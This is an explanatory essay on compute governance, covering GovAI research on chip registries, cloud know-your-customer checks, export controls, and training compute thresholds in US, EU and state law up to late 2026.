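# Compute governance as oversight: the case made by GovAI researchers and their co-authors

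## What does it mean to govern AI through computing power?

Compute governance means using computing power to carry out policy on artificial intelligence. A government does this when it bans the sale of certain chips to a rival country, pays for a supercomputer that university researchers can use, or requires companies to report very large computing jobs. The term also covers research into what else governments could do with computing power. Much of that research comes from people at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation in Oxford, and their co-authors elsewhere.

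"Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI. A model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little until the network does well on a mass of examples. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write some code. Both require huge amounts of arithmetic, which developers run on AI chips, high-end chips made for data centres rather than for laptops or games consoles. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Researchers write it as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations means a one followed by twenty-six zeros. Most developers do not own enough AI chips and rent them from a compute provider, usually a large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

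Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper's nineteen authors come from OpenAI, GovAI, several Cambridge institutes and about a dozen other organisations. They offer its twelve policy mechanisms as illustrations and write that they "vary significantly in their views" on which mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Being an author did not mean endorsing every claim in the paper. Five authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, so readers may worry that the paper leans towards the interests of AI developers. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise that worry themselves in GovAI's summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, and call the suspicion healthy.

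### Why compute, rather than data, code or people

The argument's two premises are that compute matters a great deal for frontier models (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time) and that governments can control it in practice.

To argue that compute is important to AI, Sastry and colleagues rely mainly on figures from Epoch, a research group that keeps data on AI models. Training compute for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and rose 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Chips improved far more slowly, with computing power per dollar doubling every two to two and a half years, or between 35- and 90-fold over the same period. Most of the remaining growth came from developers spending more on larger clusters of chips.

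Developers had a reason to use more compute. Researchers have found "scaling laws", by which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as the developer increases compute, data and model size. These laws are much less reliable for any single skill, which can appear quite suddenly. Training compute is therefore a fair guide to a model's general capability, but a worse guide to whether it can do a particular dangerous thing.

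The claim that compute is governable rests on four properties.

- **Detectability.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of AI chips, usually in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling.
- **Excludability.** Whoever possesses a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot spend the same capacity at the same moment. Published code has neither feature. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed.
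- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and measure their speed, their memory and the bandwidth between them.
- **Supply chain concentration.** Very few companies can design or make the most advanced chips, or the machines that print them, and a newcomer needs many years and billions of dollars to join them.

The authors rated compute on these properties against the other ingredients of AI, and against the trained model that comes out at the end:

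| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements, and some individual cells are debatable, but the general pattern is hard to dispute. Data, algorithms and models are information, which people can copy at almost no cost. Researchers' skill is hard to measure, and controlling it raises civil liberties concerns. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and few of them are AI chips. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Cambridge institute where one of the lead authors worked, gives the paper's estimate that AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one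 in 400,000 of all chips.

Concentration is the property most likely to change, and the paper's market shares, which date from 2020 to 2023, may have changed since. At that time the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the main type of AI chip), and the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines on which TSMC depends. The clearest change by late 2026 is in the rental of computing power, a market the paper described as dominated by three American cloud companies. "Neoclouds", newer firms that buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out, now matter enough that regulators and Nvidia are writing rules for them. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that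 Nvidia makes these firms name their customers before it allocates any chips. A regulator thus has more compute providers to watch than in 2024, but the companies further up the chain still seem able to decide who gets supplied.

### Why rules on the use of AI are not enough

In most industries, governments regulate harmful uses of a product or make its manufacturer liable for damage. Sastry and colleagues expect similar rules for AI. They argue that these rules alone could not prevent the most severe harms, and that governments must therefore also regulate how models are developed, before anyone deploys them.

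This is partly because copies are hard to find. Training takes thousands of chips, but a single copy of the finished model may run on a few dozen. If the developer publishes the weights, or a hacker or an insider steals them, anyone with modest hardware can run the model without regulators noticing. The thieves may well be criminals or hostile states, and the threat of a fine does little to deter them.

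The other difficulty is that harm can spread far beyond the place where a model is used. A regulator who watches only sensitive deployments, such as those in a power grid, or only very wide ones could miss someone who uses a model once, in private, to design a pathogen or computer virus and then shares the design with the world. A model could also do damage while only its developer uses it. The authors think this might be worse than a public release, since a model inside the company may have easier access to private code and to its own weights.

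The point about theft seems to me the stronger of the two in one respect: no later rule can call stolen weights back.

 

Still, the argument establishes a need for rules on development, and compute matters to it only because tracking compute is the easiest way to find out who is developing what. This works for models that need a great deal of compute, but the authors concede that it does not work for small specialised models, some of which may be dangerous.

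### Visibility

Sastry and colleagues sort the possible uses of compute in governing AI into three capacities. Visibility is policymakers' ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. Allocation means influencing which AI systems people build, and when, by changing who gets compute. Enforcement means using compute to prevent or respond to violations of AI rules. The three overlap. For example, a regulator that cuts off a company's chips for breaking a safety rule is using allocation for enforcement, and first needs visibility to detect the breach.

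The least intrusive way to gain visibility is to use public information, as researchers already did in 2024. Developers often keep their training compute secret, but outsiders can estimate it, and large data centres are visible in satellite images. The resulting information is coarse, because most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware and satellite images don't show who is renting the machines.

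Compulsory reporting fills some of that gap. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second and training runs above a compute threshold. It also provided for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The authors worry that reporting could invite espionage, because rival companies and foreign intelligence services would want the information a regulator collects.

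An international chip registry was only a proposal in 2024. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of AI chips, and auditors would compare the registry with the chips that customers actually hold. If a chip were missing, auditors could trace it to its last registered owner. Each chip would need an identifier that a smuggler cannot remove or fake. One candidate is the "physically unclonable function", a kind of fingerprint for each chip, but the authors leave open how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. They worry less about secret factories making unregistered "ghost chips", because so few companies can make advanced chips.

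A registry would show where chips are and who owns them, but not what they are being used for. That is hard to tell from the chip itself, which handles only very low-level instructions, and reading a customer's code would expose trade secrets and perhaps personal data. Compute providers can learn something without reading code. They bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much each customer uses, and most customers use too little to train a frontier model. Network traffic also helps distinguish training from serving users, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data from local storage.

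In more ambitious versions, the chip would keep a cryptographic log that the developer could later show to an inspector, or the developer could prove how much compute a training run had used. The precedent is nuclear arms control, where "information barriers" let inspectors confirm that a warhead is what its owner declares without learning its design. The authors describe many of these techniques as being at an early stage. They are interested in them partly for diplomatic reasons. During the Cold War, mistaken American estimates of Soviet missile numbers created pressure for a bigger American arsenal, and large, unexplained investments in compute could have a similar effect.

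### Allocation

Governments were already allocating compute in 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union fund public computing for researchers who cannot outbid companies for chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest aiming such subsidies more narrowly, at technologies that reduce risk, so that defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases are developed before the tools that make them necessary. They add that chips are of little use without people who know how to run them, which also limits redistribution to poorer countries. Many of these countries lack the electricity supply and engineers for a large data centre, so Sastry and colleagues think a subsidised share of existing capacity would help sooner than a shipment of chips.

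A joint international project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics laboratory, would go much further. Countries would pool money for a very large cluster and decide together whether to use it for frontier models, applications in the public interest, or research on AI safety. Rival states could raise their contributions gradually while watching each other, and the more a country put in, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of the same size. But the authors point out that the project might be among the most radical expansions of the power of international organisations in history, and that nobody has agreed how to govern it. In the worst case, an oppressive government would capture it. They also list changing the overall pace of AI progress as a use of allocation.

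The most developed example of allocation is denying compute. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI and much of the equipment and software for making them, and tightened the rules a year later. Critics said the controls would cost American firms revenue and push China to build its own supply chain, and they could point to an advanced 7-nanometre chip that appeared in Huawei's phones in 2023. Defenders answered that China had been working towards independence long before 2022.

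Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Washington has loosened its controls to allow Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case, though Nvidia has stopped selling them there. Congressional leaders have agreed to tighten the controls by attaching three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not become law as of early December 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the newer Blackwell generation to China for at least eighteen months. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The Chip Security Act concerns smuggling. The controls also now cover rented chips. Since 19 November, Faisal writes, the Commerce Department has required overseas data centres to obtain a licence before renting more than a set amount of computing power to firms headquartered in China.

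Smuggling is a serious test of the claim that chips are easy to detect and withhold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Whoever holds a chip can easily keep it from a buyer, but this is much harder for a government thousands of miles away once the chip has been resold two or three times.

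The idea of a chip registry has come closest to practice in response to this problem. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and accepts periodic audits as one of several methods. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip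 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

On 30 November Nvidia announced a tracking requirement of its own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that neoclouds outside the United States will have to run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which records the identity and location of each chip for government audits and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The software estimates location from server data and from communication delays, since a signal that returns quickly cannot have travelled far. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at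 best. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai, but not to identify a particular building.

All this falls well short of the registry in the 2024 paper. These arrangements are American and partly private, and their purpose is to keep chips out of China. A regulator would learn very little from them about what a developer in California is training.

### Enforcement

A regulator can enforce rules on AI with fines and prosecutions, or by having cloud companies withhold compute from customers who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues also consider building a rule into the chip itself, so that it would apply wherever the chip went and whoever owned it. They call this kind of enforcement "highly speculative" and present the following ideas as directions for research.

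One proposal is to limit how chips connect. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. A manufacturer could make chips that communicate at full speed within a small, fixed group and only slowly with anything outside it. The buyer could still do much useful work with them but could not efficiently assemble a cluster for frontier training. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, present this as a more targeted alternative to banning exports outright, but say that such chips did not exist. The right speed limit was also unknown, and a badly chosen one would slow harmless work.

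Remote licensing would let a regulator control chips after they are sold. A small extra processor on the chip would hold a digital certificate that the regulator renews from time to time. If the certificate expired, the chip would slow down or stop. A government could then control what people do with exported chips instead of guessing in advance which buyers to trust. However, anyone who broke into the system could also disable data centres remotely, and the authors think remote licensing may be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

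Under multiparty control, chips would start a very large training run only after several parties, perhaps the developer, a regulator and an independent auditor, had each approved it with a cryptographic signature. American nuclear weapons have comparable locks, known as permissive action links, which require more than one authorised person. This would stop a reckless developer from going ahead alone. But it would also give every party with a key a veto over technical progress, and developers would have to share closely guarded secrets so that the other parties knew enough about the run to judge it.

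As of December 2026, the on-chip measures near adoption concern only a chip's location and do not limit what it may compute. Fleet Intelligence reports where a chip is, and the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department accept audits that involve no change to the chip.

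## How would identity checks on cloud customers work?

Compute providers already bill the customers who rent their chips, so a government can find out who those customers are without altering the chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that the United States build on this billing relationship. Providers would verify who their largest customers are, keep records on them and report the risky ones.

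The idea for these checks comes from banking. American banks must identify their customers and the people who ultimately own them, examine risky customers more closely, and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers.

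### Renting what one may not buy

The most urgent purpose was to close a gap in the export controls on chips. Chinese firms could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a Commerce Department opinion, given in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, that the export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. For example, a Singapore company called Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself, which would break the export rules.

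Egan and Heim's scheme would cover American customers as well as foreign ones, because they also wanted the government to know who was developing frontier models domestically. It would apply only to very large customers. They suggested starting at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the most capable models. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold, and a developer that could spend an estimated $50 million on training could also afford the administrative costs. Two months later, in a comment to the Commerce Department titled *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) supported using the 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order as an initial threshold.

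A provider would add up each customer's computing use and might set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity check would lose access. The researchers expect few borderline cases, since frontier developers use vastly more computing power than anyone else. Anyone who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider usually knows about a big project before it starts.

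The customer would give the provider its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and the names of its directors. It would also identify everyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or controls it in practice. The provider would compare these details with government registries, ask in general terms what the compute is for, and watch for use that doesn't fit the answer. It would also keep a record of every large request it granted or refused.

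Cloud providers would report to the government only those customers who match a "high-risk" profile. One sign would be appearing on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Others might be unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or an order for far more compute than the leading models of the day require.

Egan and Heim propose a new unit in the Commerce Department to supervise the scheme. It would design the rules with industry, revise the threshold and punish providers that ignore their duties. It would have far fewer companies to watch than FinCEN, which had a budget of $229 million for 2024, but at first it would know much less than the companies it regulates.

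The last part of the plan is international. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write common standards against money laundering, and it publishes a list of countries that fall short. The authors want something similar for compute, starting with Japan and with European countries, which host about a quarter of the world's data centres.

### Why the authors prefer this to blocking chip sales

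A cloud provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses, cap it, or switch it off at any time. A government could therefore leave small users alone, stop large ones, and change the rules quickly if a new model turned out to be dangerous. By contrast, once a chip has left the country, the seller cannot recall it or control how the buyer uses it, and the buyer can combine it with others into a large cluster.

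For this reason the authors opposed a blanket ban on cloud access for China, which a bill in Congress had proposed in July 2023. They wanted to deny above-threshold compute only to firms on the Entity List. They thought a ban would cost American providers business and encourage China to build its own supply. But waiting carries a risk they do not dwell on, because a provider that cuts off a customer's access to chips cannot take back a model the customer has already trained and downloaded.

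### What a provider can tell from the bill

A worked example shows how precise the control is. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose this one averages 30% of its top speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

990 × 10^12 × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^21 operations per chip

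A training run of 10^26 operations would then need about 43,000 H100s for three months. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates about 60,000, with utilisation of 34%. That estimate implies a slower chip, with a top speed of about 630 trillion operations a second. On either estimate, the customer would be renting one of the world's larger clusters as of 2024, and the provider would almost certainly notice.

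Newer chips make the cluster smaller. Nvidia rates its Blackwell-generation B200 at about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so about 19,000 would do the same work. If the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, fewer than 10,000 are enough. The bill does not show which format the customer used, so a cautious provider has to assume the faster one.

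A provider knows from billing data which chips a customer had, how many, and for how long, so it can work out the most compute the customer could have used. A customer with 500 H100s for 90 days cannot have performed more than 8 × 10^24 operations, even at full speed on 8-bit numbers, so the provider can ignore that customer. Heim and colleagues consider these records very hard for a customer to falsify, unlike a name or an address.

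The provider cannot tell from them what the work was. The 43,000 chips could have trained one frontier model, trained dozens of small ones, or run a finished model for millions of users. Even if all the work went into one model, trials and revisions can bring the developer's total compute to two to four times that of the final training run. The provider also doesn't learn what data the developer used or whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. Heim and Egan list control over "end use" among the advantages of the cloud, but they mean the volume of compute, which indicates a project's size but not its purpose.

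Technical records can help a provider work out what a customer is running. Many providers already log power consumption and the traffic between machines, and training has a recognisable pattern. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software trained on such records distinguished ten kinds of AI job with 95% accuracy. They warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could send an innocent customer's name to a regulator. Training would be harder still to detect if a customer tried to disguise it.

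### Four roles for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* makes the identity check part of a larger scheme in which cloud providers would have four roles. One would be to secure models and data against theft. The authors think a careful provider and customer can already keep out most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not a hostile state's hackers. Another role would be to keep records of who used how much compute, so that investigators could trace a model's developer after an accident.

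The third role is verification, which means checking what a customer says about its work. If a developer said it had trained several small models, the provider could compare that claim with the customer's pattern of use. Finally, providers would sometimes enforce rules, for example by withholding chips until a developer proved that it had told the government about a large training run. Providers can already close a customer's account, so the obstacle is legal. The authors note that in 2024 no American authority could explicitly order a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later, and that the powers over domestic developers were even weaker.

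All four roles depend on a willing provider. Yet the provider earns money from every hour of computing it rents out, and a strict check can lose it a customer. The conflict of interest is worst where the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google, or close partners, as OpenAI and Microsoft were. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in these cases, since both sides profit from rapid progress. They suggest spot checks, a scheme for whistleblowers, licences for the providers themselves, and perhaps antitrust action against the closest partnerships. The Bank of Boston case suggests that these measures will do little without real penalties.

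### Could developers get round it?

A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to check it. Egan and Heim allow for including such companies, though they think this would probably need a new executive order, and Heim and colleagues insist that a company must not avoid the checks by calling its use "internal". But including these companies amounts to asking them to report on themselves. This is a serious objection because the most advanced work takes place at, or in partnership with, the largest cloud companies. For them, the identity check adds little, and the scheme needs outside inspectors.

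Other developers might split a training run between several providers, much as some bank customers break up a large sum to stay under the $10,000 at which banks must report a transaction. Egan and Heim reply that providers could compare their customer lists through private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the names that appear on both. Competition law might get in the way, although US regulators have accepted similar sharing of information about cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues add that providers should also measure how fast a customer uses compute. Someone who trains for a month with one provider and then moves the half-trained model to another may stay below the threshold at both, but needs a frontier-sized cluster each time. That reply is convincing as long as frontier training requires thousands of chips close together, which would change if developers learned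 to train well on many small clusters far apart.

Shell companies are a harder problem. In 2023 Egan and Heim cited a federal rule, due to take effect in January 2024, that would make companies disclose their real owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. They also suggest that officials investigate suspicious customers directly. This is feasible because so few customers rent at this scale, but it may be slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and ABC News describes a criminal inquiry still under way in November 2026. Megaspeed is itself a compute provider, so a scheme that relied on providers to report their customers would not have exposed it.

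The authors respond to privacy concerns by saying that the scheme needs only billing data, which providers already hold, and concerns a few large companies rather than individuals. This works for the basic identity check, but verifying anything about data or safety tests would mean looking inside the customer's work. "Confidential computing" could avoid this if it matures, because the chip itself would certify a fact about a job without revealing the rest. Foreign customers may also reasonably distrust what the Chinese and US governments would do with their access. Heim and colleagues point out that China can compel its companies to help its intelligence services, and that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to obtain access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

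Such customers could move to a cloud in another country. The authors concede that the United States cannot prevent this alone for long. They hope for common standards, and Heim and colleagues suggest a "club" whose members get advanced chips only if they adopt the scheme. That would give other governments a strong reason to join, but only while the United States and its allies make the best chips.

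### From the 2024 proposal to the rule of November 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, it covered even the smallest foreign customers and left out Americans. Critics said that checking everyone would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and American competitiveness.

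The department had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting training runs. An order Trump had signed in 2021 still gave a basis for the identity checks, but no general duty seems to have followed. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). The bill would be largely unnecessary if reporting were already compulsory.

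Congress has come closer to acting on remote access itself. A bill that Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025 would extend export controls to rented chips. It had passed the House by mid-November 2026 but had not become law.

The Commerce Department acted first, with the licence rule for overseas data centres that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that serves Chinese companies above the limit. The rule also covers customers from other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies to American chips anywhere in the world, so a Chinese customer gains nothing by switching from an American cloud to a Malaysian one that uses them. Data centres that already served such customers have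 90 days to obtain a licence. The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At 30% utilisation, they would take about fourteen years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule applies to much smaller projects than Egan and Heim had in mind, and it selects customers by country, which they had advised against. Overseas data centres that serve these companies must now identify their end users, as Egan and Heim wanted, but the government learns nothing from the rule about what American developers are training.

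## What is a training compute threshold for, and does it still work?

A cloud provider can estimate how many operations a customer performed, but someone has to decide how many are enough to matter. A compute threshold does this in law by setting an amount of training compute above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 set it at 10^25. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend such thresholds, but only for a modest purpose.

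Heim and Koessler reason from compute to risk in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, its error on the training task. Lower loss tends to bring more capability. More capability tends to bring more risk, because people can misuse the model for worse things and more people come to depend on it. Scaling laws support the first step, but the second is less regular, and on a few tasks larger models even did worse than smaller ones. The risk a capable model poses depends on things outside it, such as how many people want to do harm and how good society's defences are. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

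Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to serve as an initial filter that picks out the models a regulator needs to know about and the developer needs to test. The test results should then determine which safeguards each model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) likewise argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler allow an exception for precautions that cannot wait for the tests, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, as long as the developer can relax them if the model turns out to be harmless. Other laws use similar filters. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create.

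### Why count operations instead of testing the model?

Heim and Koessler claim six advantages for training compute. It tracks risk, if only roughly, and it is easy to calculate. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (another name for a weight) for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 400 billion parameters and 12.5 trillion tokens of training data would need:

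6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.25 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations

The developer chooses both quantities in advance, so it can estimate the total before training begins. It also cannot easily evade the threshold, because using less compute with the same methods gives a weaker model. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure. Cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler put the price of chips for 10^25 operations at about $7 million, and for 10^26 at $70 million, so a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups.

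They rated eleven possible measures on these features. The main rivals to compute came out as follows:

| | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to circumvent | Known before training | Outsiders can verify | Tracks cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
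| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |

Compute ranks first or joint first in every column except the most important one. The paper calls the ratings a first pass, but the reasons behind them are fairly solid. Capability tests can show that a model has a skill, but they can't easily show that it lacks one. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and a developer can choose tests that make its model look good. Risk estimates address harm directly, but there is little history to base them on. The number of users is unknown before release and irrelevant if someone steals the model. "Effective compute" adjusts for better methods by estimating how much compute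 an older method would have needed for the same performance, but researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use.

### A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations

Training the model in the calculation above would use about 13,000 H100 chips for three months and cost roughly $21 million in chip time at the 2024 estimate. Its training compute falls between the two thresholds.

Under the EU Act, a model's developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can learn this before training starts. Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, place that moment at the point where the developer commits its chips to the main run, in a 2025 study also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They also propose a fuller report after training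 and another when the model is finished.

The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its data centre against attack. A code of practice gives the details. Heim and Koessler wanted the code to make the safeguards depend on the test results, not only on the operation count.

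The developer can also try to rebut the presumption, and so escape these extra duties, by showing that the model poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler consider this right an important correction to a crude measure. But the best evidence comes from testing a finished model, and the developer may have to notify the Commission before the model is finished. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the planned model with existing ones, which would work better for a routine design than for a new one. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing a systemic risk, using criteria such as its data and number of users.

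The American order would have placed no requirements on this developer. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about its training plans, how it secured the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. No developer had officially reported a model of that size by July 2024. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Since the order was revoked, no general federal threshold of this kind has replaced it.

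California and New York have adopted the order's threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, and large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26 and is due to take effect in January 2027. The example model is initially below both thresholds, but SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that used another 7 × 10^25 operations to improve the model would bring it to California's threshold.

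In Europe the duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover even models that a company never releases. The Commission may not be able to look closely at all these models, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

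### Is compute too poor a proxy?

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, thinks governments chose the wrong measure. Her 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Neither the US government nor the EU explained why it chose its threshold, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

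Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily beat Falcon, which has 180 billion. Better data, better training methods and new designs help small models catch up.

These comparisons are weaker than they look because they use parameter counts rather than operations. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb above, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute, and both models are below every general threshold. Still, a fivefold gap is enough to show that ranking models by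 compute is unreliable.

Hooker also shows that the rules did not specify how to count a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for each input, or a product that combines several models. Safety training barely changes the number of operations, so models with and without it can have nearly the same count. A developer could avoid the order's biology threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training data. At least one model exceeded that threshold sixfold without seeming more dangerous than its predecessors. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts to the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Cohere, which sells models and so has a stake in how they are regulated, makes much the same case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

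Heim and Koessler reply that the critique "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy, and even cite Hooker for it, but argue that a first filter can acceptably include some harmless models. The 2025 paper *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* makes the same point about registration, where a mistake means that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the models trained with the most compute have consistently been the frontier language models, so new dangers should appear there first.

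That answers the objection about harmless models above the threshold well, but it works less well for dangerous models below it, because the filter doesn't trigger a review of them. The Commission can designate smaller models, which helps, but only if it notices them.

### What happens as training gets cheaper?

Developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that classifies images with 93% accuracy. Training one cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe the process with a simple formula:

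performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is the number of operations that a given sum of money buys, and f_a is the performance that a developer gets from those operations. Better hardware raises f_h, and better algorithms raise f_a. Only changes in f_a affect whether a fixed threshold still matches a given level of capability. Cheaper chips let more companies reach 10^25 operations, but they don't make a model trained with that many more capable.

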